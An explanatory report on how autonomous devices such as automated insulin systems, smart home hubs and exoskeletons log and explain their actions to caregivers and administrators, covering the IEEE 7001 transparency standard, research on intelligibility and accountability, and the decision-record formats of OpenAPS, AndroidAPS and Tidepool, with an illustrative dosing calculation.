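# How smart devices report their actions to administrators: logs, audit trails and explanations

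## What does it mean for a device to report to an administrator, and why should it?

An autonomous device uses sensor data and a stored policy to choose and carry out some of its actions without a command for each one. Aircraft autopilots are an old example. Newer devices dose medicine, control locks and heating, and move people's limbs in homes, clinics and care settings. Because nobody orders each action, the people responsible for the device can easily fail to learn what it did or why. Devices can report this information through status displays, warnings, stored logs and answers to questions. Researchers have studied such reporting under several names, chiefly transparency, intelligibility, accountability and reviewability, each with a somewhat different idea of what a good report is for.

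### Three devices and the people around them

An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that adjusts the dose every few minutes as glucose rises and falls. Suppose a seven-year-old with type 1 diabetes wears one. She is the assisted person, the person the device serves. Her parents enter meals and respond to alarms, and clinic staff set the glucose target and dosing ratios. The parents and clinic staff are administrators, the people who set up, supervise or are responsible for a device. Many adults with diabetes run their own systems, so they are both the assisted person and an administrator.

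A home hub is a small computer that controls locks, lamps and heating through rules such as "unlock the front door when the carer's phone arrives". In the flat of a woman with dementia, her daughter may hold the owner account from another city and a care agency may have a second login, so the woman lives with rules that other people wrote. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the legs of a person who cannot walk unaided. The wearer is the assisted person, a physiotherapist sets the step length and amount of support, and a technician maintains the motors and software.

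In this report, a policy is the set of rules, limits and settings that determine what a device may or must do in given conditions. A log is a time-stamped record of events, written as they happen. A decision record is the log entry for one decision, and it contains the inputs, the rule or calculation applied, the action chosen and the result. An audit trail links records so that another person can reconstruct what happened, in what order and under which policy. An explanation answers a "why" question in a form the person asking can use.

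Suppose the hub in the mother's flat unlocks the front door at 02:14. A bare log records only the time and the word "unlocked". The decision record adds that the kitchen smoke sensor had triggered, that a fire rule applied and that the lock confirmed the command. The audit trail also shows that someone at the care agency added the fire rule one afternoon three weeks earlier, and that the door relocked at 02:40. An explanation for the daughter might read: "The door unlocked because the kitchen smoke sensor went off, and the care agency's fire rule unlocks it for the fire brigade."

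When people say a device "tells" them something, they may mean any of four kinds of report, which fail in different ways. Live status shows the device's present state on a screen. The app shows an open lock at 02:20, but at seven the daughter sees a locked door and no sign that anything happened. An alert is a message the device sends unprompted when a condition is met, so someone must have thought of that condition in advance. A stored record can cover events nobody foresaw, but someone has to open it to learn about them. An explanation selects and interprets parts of the record to answer one question, so it can be wrong even when the record is right. A device may offer any one of these without the rest. An ordinary thermostat shows its status but keeps no history, and a cheap smoke alarm only gives an alert.

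### How much disclosure, and to whom: the IEEE standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to make the transparency of autonomous systems testable. It published its standard, IEEE 7001-2021 (P7001 in draft), on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard is free to read and expressly covers assisted living robots. Its general principle, according to IEEE, is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

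Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind the draft standard in *IEEE P7001*. They define transparency as "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a ...", where the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is narrower and refers to the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and how it makes decisions. Under this definition of transparency, a log that only an engineer can read may make an insulin system transparent to the engineer, but it does not make it transparent to a parent.

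For that reason the draft has no single score. It names five groups of stakeholders: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, investigators of incidents and accidents, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, had sketched the groups earlier in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), with the remark that an elderly relative does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that designers can achieve), and each level is a property that an assessor either finds in the system or does not. In abbreviated form, and for robots only, the levels for two of the groups are these:

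| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that captures and replays the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a spoken or written answer | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
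| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, whereas a designer may give end users level 2 in place of level 1. For investigators, the hard step is from level 2, a plain log, to level 4, a decision record. A logger can read sensor values and motor commands from outside the control program, but the reasons for a decision are inside the program, where a robot's ordinary programming interface gives no access. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

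A high level is not always worth its cost. Winfield and colleagues choose level 3 for investigators in their example of a fictional robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. They expect safety-critical systems to need a higher level, and leave the choice to an ethical risk assessment of each product. An insulin system or an exoskeleton would rank well above a vacuum cleaner in any such assessment, because a wrong action can injure someone within minutes.

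The minimum for compliance is very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a care robot with a printed manual and no log would pass. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to report only that a system complies, and they want assessors to report the level for each of the five groups. A care manager choosing a product should ask for all five levels.

The administrator has no obvious place among the draft's five groups. The daughter with the owner account is an end user when she wonders why the door opened. If her mother has wandered out through it and fallen, the daughter becomes the first accident investigator, but with only an end user's tools. The published standard partly solves this by dividing users into non-expert users, domain experts and superusers. A relative is usually a non-expert, a diabetes nurse is usually a domain expert, and a technician or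 care manager who configures devices for others is closest to a superuser. These categories fit loosely because one person can combine them. For example, the daughter has a superuser's powers over the hub but a non-expert's knowledge of it.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a rival checklist, drops the sorting by stakeholder on the ground that no clear line separates one stakeholder from another. It also notes that P7001's own worked example, a medical diagnosis system, gives no indication of how confident the system is and does not support contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened and not another. Both omissions would matter to administrators. A parent who reads that the pump gave extra insulin at three in the morning wants to know whether the glucose reading behind the dose was reliable, and why the pump did not sound an alarm and wait.

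The drafters also disagreed over whether a log alone is enough. Some doubted that a system should put its records into context, because the system's explanation is an interpretation and can introduce bias and error that the raw entries did not contain. An administrator therefore needs both an explanation short enough to read and the underlying record to check it against.

### Finding faults

Automation that compensates for a fault also hides it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, gives two examples from aviation. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, a large fuel leak made one wing lighter than the other, and the autopilot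 quietly kept the plane level. That crew found out in time because the second officer noticed, and mentioned, that the gauge reading was falling for a tank that should not have been feeding the engines.

Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, imagines a captain who hands the controls either to an autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. To the captain, both are automation. But a first officer who had to correct harder and harder would probably mention it, and the autopilot does not. Norman also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not take the silence as a sign of trouble because this captain rarely answered anyone. Norman concludes that missing feedback causes such accidents, whether a person or a machine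 has the controls.

The insulin system is a close parallel. If the pump's tubing starts to block, the control program will order more and more insulin to lower a rising glucose level, and a parent looking at the live status may see only a somewhat high reading. A line in the daily report showing that the pump has ordered far more insulin than usual for the hour would alert the parent to the problem, as the first officer would.

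Norman's cases also show that people can miss information even when it is available. The autopilots moved the real control wheel, so it turned slowly in front of three people as evidence of the fuel imbalance. When a crew replayed the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer also failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the accident report. Norman thought more alarms were a poor remedy because a cockpit full of instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold irritates the crew and teaches them little. He wanted something like the running commentary of a good crew, continual and unobtrusive, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it in general. A monitor is easy to write for one known fault, but hard to write for faults in other systems that nobody has listed.

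He also explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to keep a wing level has finished once the wing stays level, so reporting looks like an extra until the equipment fails.

### Correcting a bad policy

A device can work exactly as its makers intended and still do the wrong thing, because its rule is wrong for the person or the day. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, thought this was unavoidable in systems that act on what they sense of their surroundings. *Intelligibility and Accountability*, their 2001 paper, argues that much of what matters about people cannot be sensed or reliably inferred. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature, but it cannot tell that the room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a run. People must therefore keep correcting such systems,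 and to do so they have to see what information the system is using.

The thermostat is their example of a device that does this well, because it displays the temperature it is trying to reach. If the room is too hot but the target is reasonable, the owner can conclude that the machinery has failed. If the target is unreasonable, the owner can turn the dial. The display helps the owner distinguish a fault, which calls for a repairer, from a bad policy, which calls for whoever sets the rules.

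Bellotti and Edwards therefore propose a requirement they call intelligibility. Systems that act on inferences must be able to show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". Home automation most easily omits the second item, how the system knows. Suppose the hub turns the heating off because a separate presence service reported the flat empty, which it had inferred from the location of the mother's phone. A log line reading "nobody home, heating off" correctly describes the rule the hub followed, but it doesn't help the daughter, who needs to learn that the phone's battery had died. Bellotti and Edwards warned against this design, in which an application takes its conclusions from separate components and cannot explain how they arose. They say the remedy may involve changing the components themselves.

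They use "accountability" to mean a duty that people have. When a system relays one person's actions to another, it should disclose who is acting and what they have done. In the flat, the log should distinguish a door opened by a rule from one opened remotely by the daughter or the agency.

Devices that disclose their actions must also give users control, and Bellotti and Edwards base the amount of control on how uncertain the user's intention is. When there is slight doubt, the system may act, provided the user has an effective way to correct it. When there is serious doubt, it should ask for confirmation first, and when there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. This scheme is weaker for assistive devices because some of their actions, such as giving a dose of insulin or taking a step on a staircase, cannot be undone. The scheme should therefore account for possible harm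 as well as doubt.

### Matching trust to performance

Supervisors who trust a device too little will override its good decisions or switch it off, and those who trust it too much will stop checking it. Winfield and colleagues expect transparency to help with both problems because it "both builds and calibrates confidence". In their example, a nervous user can ask a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and gradually gets an idea of how it will behave.

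Too much trust is the harder problem, because a device that performs well encourages it. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people overseeing it become complacent. If a hub has made the right choices for a year, the daughter has little reason to keep opening the app.

Reports could counter that, but they could also make it worse. In discussing the limits of their own standard, Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in the model they were using. A fluent reason for every action is reassuring whether or not the action was right. For administrators to trust a device the right amount, its reports must also include failed commands, doubtful readings and the occasions when someone had to step in. Trials are needed to show whether reports of any kind improve supervision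 in practice.

### Holding someone answerable

When a device hurts somebody, people want to know who is responsible. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) describes accountability as assigning responsibility for an event and working out who owes an explanation and to whom. This is difficult with connected devices because a single action may involve products from several companies. For example, a sensor from one company feeds a cloud service from another, whose output triggers a lock from a third. A false reading from the sensor can cause damage much later and somewhere else.

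Norval and colleagues propose reviewability, which means that designers should build and run systems so that others can later examine the whole arrangement, including the human decisions around it. Besides records of the technology, this includes who chose a supplier, what tests they ran and what they knew of the risks. Norval and colleagues do not want everything written down. The record must be relevant to the kind of accountability at stake, accurate (correct, complete and representative), proportionate to the transparency the situation requires, and understandable to the people who receive it. Proportion matters because, as they point out, capturing information about a system is itself a form of surveillance, and in a home the person being watched is usually the assisted person.

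A hypothetical road accident in a smart city illustrates the method. The street lights had dimmed on a busy road, and a witness wondered whether the darkness had contributed to the accident. The lighting company's logs showed that its system had dimmed the lights because a mapping service reported no cars or pedestrians there. The mapping company's release records showed a faulty update at the time. An investigator could trace this chain by knowing what information each system had passed to the next, without reading anyone's source code. The daughter's problem is similar, with a door lock in place of the street lights and a phone-location service in place of the mapping service.

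Besides helping people who are injured, a device's records help engineers repair faults and spot odd behaviour before it does damage. A manufacturer can use them to show that it acted properly, which gives companies a motive to keep good records but also to slant them in their own favour.

### The objection that seeing is not understanding

All these arguments assume that a person who can see what a device did is in a better position to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, attack this assumption. They argue that calls for transparency rest on a chain of reasoning in which observation produces insight, insight becomes the knowledge needed to govern, and so whoever sees a system can hold it to account. This reasoning assumes, among other things, that the audience is competent and involved, and that it goes on to act. They present ten limitations of transparency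 and judge it inadequate for understanding algorithms, much less governing them. They would rather people look across a system, at the humans and machines it connects, than look inside it.

The objection applies to devices in two ways. The daughter may open a log of several hundred lines and learn nothing from it. Or she may understand the log but be unable to change the behaviour she dislikes, because it comes from the manufacturer's software and none of her settings affect it.

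Other work supports the objection on logs in particular. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency technologies that rely on logs, observes that even an honest release of information may communicate nothing, and that governments did not gain public trust by opening their files. According to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), people who see information without understanding it can be left with a false sense of power, and disclosure can shift burdens onto users who lack the training to handle them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) cites experiments in which people given clear, readable models made no better decisions.

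Those who reply mostly accept the objection and narrow their claim. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that an organisation can share all its code and documents and still not be transparent if the relevant audience does not understand them. Accountability, they argue, needs a critical audience, people with both the interest and the ability to question what they read. A care provider therefore needs to give somebody the job of reading the logs and the time to do it. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow a distinction between nominal transparency, where the information exists, and effective transparency, where people can use it. They call transparency "meaningful" only when it connects with people's lives and gives them some possibility of acting. Norval and colleagues included comprehensibility in their test from the start, and they already look across a system by following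 data from one organisation to the next.

The objection is also weaker for many administrators than for the people Ananny and Crawford had in mind. They were writing about algorithms in public life, in fields such as policing and healthcare, where the person affected seldom has any control over the system. The daughter, however, can delete the fire rule or ring the agency, and a nurse can change a glucose target. A report that an administrator understands therefore does lead to a remedy when the problem is a bad policy. The objection still mostly holds for defects in the manufacturer's own software, where a report helps only if it reaches someone who can change the software or compel the company to do so.

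The worry about burdens is harder to answer. In the invented road accident, the car's software failed to detect either the pedestrian or the red light, and its vision model was seven months out of date. The carmaker conceded that the records showed this failure, but argued that the driver should have been installing the updates. The model's supplier produced its own records, which showed that it had already discussed the low-light problem with the carmaker. The investigator faulted the carmaker for relying on drivers to update the software. A family might not have an investigator. The daughter can use the reports sent to her phone every night as evidence against a manufacturer, but the manufacturer can also use them to show that it informed her.

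## What should the record of one decision contain?

A device can report to a family only what it recorded when it acted. OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, is a good case for studying what to record, because its code and record format are public and it attaches a written reason to each dose it recommends. In 2015 only its cofounders used it, but thousands of people with type 1 diabetes have since built their own from an existing pump, a glucose sensor and a small computer. According to OpenAPS, safety depends partly on users being able to "fully inspect what it is doing and why". The original algorithm therefore has no machine learning and works out doses with the same simple sums patients already do.

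### From a glucose reading to a dose

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow all day, called the basal rate and measured in units per hour. A bolus is a larger dose given at once, usually for a meal. The original OpenAPS algorithm never gives a bolus and instead raises or lowers the basal rate, typically for half an hour at a time. If a fault made the program keep repeating a bolus command, the pump could deliver a lethal amount, whereas repeating a temporary basal command only makes it last a little longer.

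The calculation needs four main numbers. The sensor supplies the current glucose level, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Active insulin, or "insulin on board" (IOB), is insulin from earlier doses that has not yet had its effect. OpenAPS counts it relative to the normal basal rate, so the figure can be negative after a period of reduced delivery. The sensitivity factor is the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. The target is the range in which the user and the clinic want glucose to stay. The program makes 288 decisions a day. Every five minutes it takes a new reading, predicts where glucose will end up, compares the prediction with the target and adjusts the basal rate if necessary.

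AndroidAPS's *How OpenAPS works* explains the arithmetic for users of AndroidAPS, a phone app that runs the same family of algorithms. The exact lines appear in tmecklem's *Determine Basal*, a copy of the program that a GitHub user posted in 2017. The central formulas are these:

- naive eventual glucose = current glucose − (active insulin × sensitivity factor)
- eventual glucose = naive eventual glucose + deviation
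- safety threshold = target minimum − 0.5 × (target minimum − 40)

The deviation term accounts for changes in glucose that insulin alone does not explain, such as those caused by a meal. The program calculates how much glucose should have changed in five minutes given the insulin now acting, and subtracts that from the change the sensor measured. It multiplies the difference by six to project it over the next half hour. If glucose is below the safety threshold and not recovering fast enough, the program stops all insulin delivery.

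These numbers are an illustration, not dosing advice. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, active insulin is 1.5 units, the sensitivity factor is 40, the target range is 100 to 120 and the normal basal rate is 1.0 unit per hour. The naive eventual glucose is 180 − (1.5 × 40) = 120. The active insulin should be lowering glucose by 2 every five minutes, but the sensor shows a rise of 1. The difference is 3, so the deviation is 6 × 3 = 18 and the eventual glucose is 120 + 18 = 138. The safety threshold is 100 − (0.5 × 60) = 70, far below the current reading, so the program has no reason to stop insulin.

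A prediction of 138 is 28 above the middle of the target range, and 28 ÷ 40 gives 0.7 units of extra insulin. To deliver that in half an hour, the pump would have to run at 2.4 units per hour, which is 1.4 more than normal.

Suppose the parents have limited the active insulin that may come from basal adjustments to 1 unit, and earlier adjustments account for 0.6 units. Only 0.4 units more are allowed, so the rate becomes 1.8 units per hour. After a list of input values, the reason text in tmecklem's copy would end "Eventual BG 138 >= 120, max_iob 1, no temp, setting 1.8U/hr". "BG" is blood glucose, "max_iob" is the parents' limit, and "no temp" means that no temporary rate was already running.

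### Why the limit belongs in the record

Without the words "max_iob 1", a parent would conclude that the program had calculated that 1.8 units per hour was enough. If the child's glucose then stayed high all evening, the parent might suspect the sensor or the insulin, when the cause was a setting the parents had chosen.

The 2017 program names this limit in its record but replaces the 0.7 units it had calculated with the 0.4 it allowed, so a reader has to recalculate the original figure from the prediction, target and sensitivity. It records its limit on the basal rate better, keeping both numbers in a phrase of the form "adj. req. rate: 2.4 to maxSafeBasal: 2".

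The record should also identify which limit reduced the dose, because it matters who set that limit. OpenAPS caps the temporary basal rate at the lowest of three figures: the pump's maximum, three times the highest scheduled basal rate of the day, and four times the current scheduled rate. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* lists further limits that the app's developers fixed by age group, such as 2 units per hour for a child's basal rate. A parent can discuss the pump's maximum with the clinic but cannot change the developers' limit from the settings menu.

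### The sample record, field by field

OpenAPS's *Understanding the determine-basal logic* prints a sample recommendation, which the program saves in a file called suggested.json:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| temp | absolute | The recommendation is a fixed rate in units per hour |
| bg | 110 | Current glucose |
| tick | −2 | Change since the last reading |
| eventualBG | 95 | Predicted glucose once the insulin has had its full effect |
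| snoozeBG | 95 | The same prediction adjusted for a recent bolus (there was none) |
| mealAssist | Off, with target 117.5, deviation −15 and some other values | Why a feature for handling meals was inactive |
| reason | "Eventual BG 95<115, setting -1.15U/hr" | Summary of why the program chose this rate |
| duration | 30 | Minutes for which the rate should run |
| rate | 0 | Recommended rate in units per hour |

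In this sample, no insulin is active, so glucose should be level, but it has been falling by an average of 2.5 every five minutes. Over half an hour that makes a deviation of −15, so the prediction is 95, below the target minimum of 115.

The reason text gives a rate of −1.15, but the rate field contains 0. A pump cannot remove insulin from the body, so the program recommends the closest available action, stopping delivery for 30 minutes. Both numbers are useful because the first is the result of the calculation and the second is the instruction for the pump. A parent who sees only the reason text could easily mistake it for a description of what the pump did.

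The −1.15 is also hard to check. The same document lists sample settings with a basal rate of 1.1, a sensitivity factor of 40 and a target range whose middle is 117.5. The prediction is 22.5 below that, which corresponds to about 0.56 units too much insulin. Withholding 0.56 units over half an hour means lowering the hourly rate by about 1.1, to roughly zero. The program gets −1.15 because it first doubles the correction. According to a comment in tmecklem's copy of the code, the doubling is meant to cut insulin faster to guard against low glucose. The reason text does not mention it. A clinician who had the reading, the settings and the reason text, but not the program, would get a different answer and might wrongly conclude that the device had made an error.

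The sample leaves out the time, the sensitivity factor and the basal rate. OpenAPS keeps these in separate input files that the program reads on each cycle. The files cover active insulin, the current temporary rate, glucose and the user's settings, and optional files cover meals and recent changes in sensitivity. If someone later edits the settings, earlier recommendations will no longer make sense beside them. A stored decision record therefore needs its own copy of the inputs, or a reliable link to the versions the program used.

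### From the reason text back to the code

A reader who does not understand a recommendation can search the program for words in the reason text. In the sample, a search for "setting" leads to the line that wrote ", setting" followed by the rate. The code above that line shows the conditions that led to it. The program had found that the prediction adjusted for a recent bolus was not above the target minimum, and that the eventual glucose was below that minimum. OpenAPS invites users who are still unsure to paste the output into a chat channel, where volunteers will discuss what the program did and whether it was the best thing to do.

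This works because the program builds up the text as it goes through its checks, so each phrase marks a branch it took on the way to the dose. The method is still awkward for a parent, and a single phrase may not identify the branch. In the 2017 copy, "setting current basal of" appears in eight places, for situations as different as a calibrating sensor and a prediction within the target range, and only the words before it show which one applied. A number or name for each branch would remove the ambiguity.

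The search also has to use the right version of the program. OpenAPS describes a default safety threshold 30 mg/dL below the target range, or 85 for a target minimum of 115. The formula in the 2017 code gives 77.5. With a steady reading of 80, the version with the threshold of 85 would stop the insulin, but the other might not. A later algorithm gives very small boluses, called supermicroboluses, every few minutes. OpenAPS limits each one to a third of the insulin required, while current AndroidAPS allows up to half.

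The same setting name can have different meanings in different algorithms. In AndroidAPS's older algorithm, the limit on active insulin (max_iob) covers only basal adjustments, but in the newer one it also covers boluses. A record that contains "max_iob 3" therefore cannot be interpreted unless it also identifies the algorithm.

### Suggested, enacted and confirmed

Caregivers usually follow an OpenAPS user through Nightscout, a web-based tool for displaying and monitoring diabetes data from a distance. It shows a status for the insulin system, and OpenAPS's *Glossary* defines five:

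- *Looping*: the program has suggested a temporary basal rate.
- *Enacted*: the system has set the rate.
- *Not Enacted*: the system took no action on the suggestion.
- *Waiting*: Nightscout has received no recent status.
- *Unknown*: OpenAPS has reported a failure, or has reported nothing for many hours.

The glossary classes "Not Enacted" as a success. Often the right decision is to send the pump no new command. If the temporary rate already running is close to the rate the program now requires, the 2017 code issues no command but still writes a reason that compares the two rates. These entries are worth keeping because a worried parent may well ask why the device did nothing.

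Whether a suggestion is carried out can also depend on the user. AndroidAPS has an "open loop" mode in which the app shows each suggestion with its rate, duration and reason, and the user presses a button to carry it out. If the suggestion is more than about nine minutes old, the app refuses it and tells the user that it sent nothing to the pump. "Not enacted" could therefore mean that no change was necessary, that the user declined or that the user pressed the button too late. An administrator would respond differently to each, so the record should include the cause.

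According to OpenAPS, the program sends a command to the pump, checks that the pump acknowledged it, and then queries the pump again to make sure that the new rate took effect. A log that stores only the command doesn't show whether the pump acknowledged it or whether the rate changed.

Supermicroboluses need stricter checks because nobody can withdraw a bolus after delivery. Before each one, the program reads the insulin level in the pump's reservoir and the pump's full treatment history, and calculates the dose. Immediately before delivery, it checks the reservoir again and confirms that no other bolus is in progress. These checks prevent the program from acting twice on one old recommendation and guard against two controllers dosing the same person at once. The 2017 program writes the expected reservoir level and the intended delivery time into the recommendation, so that a later step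 can compare them with the pump's actual state.

The pump's history can show a normal dose even if the tubing leaked or came loose from the skin and the dose never reached the child. The record should therefore identify who or what confirmed the result, for example by stating "the pump reported delivering 0.4 units" rather than "the child received 0.4 units."

### What a caregiver sees from a distance

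Whenever OpenAPS has an internet connection, it uploads glucose and pump data so that relatives can monitor them. In Nightscout, a parent at work can see the glucose curve, the predictions and a small box, called a pill, with the system's latest status. The pill for Loop, another open-source insulin app, shows when the program last ran, the temporary rate it set, the active insulin and the carbohydrates not yet absorbed. According to LoopDocs, a small lightning bolt means the system has recently set a temporary rate.

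A device can help explain a decision by plotting its predictions. AndroidAPS draws separate lines for predicted glucose with insulin alone, with the carbohydrates the user entered, and with insulin delivery stopped. Nightscout can show the same lines, but all in purple. Suppose a girl's glucose is high and rising, but the device has reduced her insulin. The reason becomes clear if a line shows that the insulin already in her body will later take her below target.

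These lines show the reason for the present dose, but they are easy to misread as forecasts of what will happen. LoopDocs' *Algorithm Overview* explains that Loop's prediction assumes no further changes to insulin delivery, although the app will almost certainly make some. If a parent sees the line heading for a dangerous low, that is the low the app adjusts insulin to prevent.

The remote display can also fail while the device keeps dosing. LoopDocs' *Nightscout Overview* notes that the status pill goes stale when the phone stops uploading. OpenAPS's *Troubleshooting Nightscout issues* describes a less obvious failure in older set-ups, where a full database could stop temporary rates, boluses or the status pill from displaying while the system was still adjusting insulin. A parent who saw the gap in the chart could wrongly assume the device had done nothing. The device should keep its own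 copy of the record and number the entries, so that a gap in the remote copy is obvious and the device can fill it later.

Some caregivers can also intervene remotely through the user's Nightscout site, using a companion app called AAPSClient, according to AndroidAPS's *Glossary*. AndroidAPS's *AAPS screens* describes a treatment history that marks each entry "NS" if it came from or went to Nightscout, and "PH" if it came from the pump's history. These labels show the route the data took, so they do not show who acted if both parents and a school nurse use the same Nightscout site.

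### Tidepool's structured alternative

OpenAPS's reason field is a sentence for people to read. Tidepool, a non-profit whose software collects data from many diabetes devices, breaks a decision into fields that another program can sort and compare. Tidepool's *Dosing Decision (dosingDecision)* defines a record type with fields for past and predicted glucose, active insulin, unabsorbed carbohydrates, the target schedule, warnings and errors. Tidepool's reason field is only a short label, such as "bolus", and its meaning depends on the app that wrote it.

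The format shows particularly well what people changed. In the example record, a user has corrected a meal from 15 to 25 grams of carbohydrate, and the record keeps both figures. It also shows that the app recommended a bolus of 2.5 units and the user requested 2. A nurse looking through a month of such records could see that a patient regularly takes less than the app recommends, and ask why. In AndroidAPS, by contrast, a user who entered the wrong amount of carbohydrate cannot edit the entry, only delete it and add another.

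Tidepool also requires every record to include its units. This is useful because British and many other clinics measure glucose in millimoles per litre rather than mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L equals 18 mg/dL. The 2017 OpenAPS program converts the target and sensitivity factor for users who prefer millimoles but leaves the deviation in mg/dL, so the reason text mixes the two scales in one line without labelling either. The term "IOB" is also ambiguous. OpenAPS includes basal adjustments in it, but according to OpenAPS, most commercial pumps count only boluses, so the pump's screen and the app can show different amounts of active insulin even when both are working correctly.

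Tidepool's dosing decision record has no dedicated field for the dose the pump delivered. Boluses and basal delivery have their own record types, and a general field can link records. An administrator who reads only the dosing decision can see what the app recommended and what the user requested, but not what the pump delivered. The record also has no dedicated field for the rule or formula behind the recommendation.

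Most fields are optional. A valid record needs only an identifier, a time, a type, a reason and units, so an app could comply without storing any glucose reading or dose. Tidepool's own example omits the required reason. A buyer or clinic comparing products should look at real records from each device, since manufacturers that use the same format may still leave fields empty.

### A general list of fields

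The same fields apply to devices that have nothing to do with insulin. The table below uses the dose from the worked example and the front door that unlocked at 02:14 because of a smoke alarm:

| Field | Insulin system | Front door |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the reading arrived, when the program chose the rate and when the pump confirmed it | Alarm, command and confirmation at 02:14 |
| Inputs | Glucose 180, active insulin 1.5 units, with the source and age of each value | Kitchen smoke sensor triggered |
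| Policy version | Program version, target 100–120, sensitivity 40, and who last changed them | The fire rule as the care agency saved it three weeks earlier |
| Rule or calculation | Eventual glucose 138, above the maximum of 120 | If the smoke sensor triggers, unlock the front door |
| Alternatives or limits | 2.4 units per hour required; the active-insulin limit reduced it to 1.8 | Without the fire rule, the door would have stayed locked |
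| Action | Command to run 1.8 units per hour for 30 minutes | Command to unlock |
| Confirmed result | The pump reports that the new rate is running | The lock reports that the bolt is open |
| Human override | None | None |

The override field should contain "none" when nobody intervened, because a blank could also mean that the device does not record interventions. When someone intervenes, the entry should identify the person and keep the device's original recommendation, as Tidepool does with insulin boluses.

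The record needs more than one time field because several clocks may be involved. Tidepool has separate fields for universal time, the device's local time, the time zone and the drift of the device's clock. Without these, a family's trip abroad or a pump clock that is ten minutes slow could make a dose appear to come before the reading that caused it.

The most useful alternative to record is usually what would have happened without the decision. Designers do not have to list everything else the device could have done. In Tidepool, when a temporary rate replaces the scheduled one, a field called "suppressed" stores the scheduled rate, if the pump makes it available. A reader can then see that the device raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.8, not just that it ran at 1.8.

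Other kinds of device already record parts of this list. Home automation software can keep a trace of each run of a rule, and the ethical black box, a proposed data recorder for robots, includes a field for the robot's decisions. The settings rarely change, so storing every field in full 288 times a day would be wasteful. A device can save each version of its policy once and put only that version's identifier in each record, provided it never overwrites an old version.

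### What a correct reason cannot show

The reason text shows how the program got from its inputs to a dose, but not whether the inputs were correct. If a sleeping child rolls onto her glucose sensor, the pressure restricts blood flow and the sensor can report a false low. The record might read "BG 62<70" and show that the program stopped her insulin. It would describe the program's calculation accurately, even though her real glucose might be 130.

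Programs can catch some bad readings. In tmecklem's copy, any value below 39 from the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) produces the reason "CGM is calibrating or in ??? state". A false but plausible reading of 62 passes this check. According to AndroidAPS, random noise in the readings can look like a rapid rise and lead to unnecessary supermicroboluses, and one older sensor, the FreeStyle Libre 1, can keep repeating old data after it fails. In both cases the app could write a sensible reason for a wrong dose.

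Records should therefore include signs of data quality, such as missing readings and the age of the latest one. AndroidAPS shows a red warning when it receives duplicate readings and a yellow one when readings arrive at irregular intervals. According to AndroidAPS, the yellow warning will always be on for users of Libre sensors, because the timing of these sensors regularly slips by a minute or two, so it cannot alert those users to a new problem. The app also lets users delete faulty readings. This is sensible for future doses, but the decision record must keep the reading that the program used, or nobody will be able to explain the resulting dose.

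A wrong setting is harder to detect than a bad reading because it affects every decision in the same way. Suppose the sensitivity factor in the worked example is set to 40, but one unit actually lowers this child's glucose by 60. Her 1.5 units of active insulin will then lower it by 90, not 60, so the naive prediction should have been 90 instead of 120. The device recommended more insulin when she may have needed less. Its reason text would show the factor of 40 and correct arithmetic, but nothing to suggest that the factor was wrong.

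To find this error, an administrator has to compare many predictions with what happened next. AndroidAPS draws a red bar whenever glucose is lower than the algorithm expected and a green bar when it is higher. A single red bar might only mean that the child had been running around, but if red bars appear on most nights for two weeks, the clinic has good reason to check the sensitivity factor.

AndroidAPS can also make this correction itself, using a feature called Autosens, which adjusts the sensitivity factor in response to recent deviations. The number the device uses may then differ from the clinic's setting. The 2017 OpenAPS program has code for the same feature, but its reason text includes only the adjusted factor, and the original goes to a separate diagnostic output. A nurse needs both numbers, because if the device has been correcting the clinic's setting in the same direction for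 weeks, the setting probably needs to change.

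## How does a log show which rule and which device caused an action?

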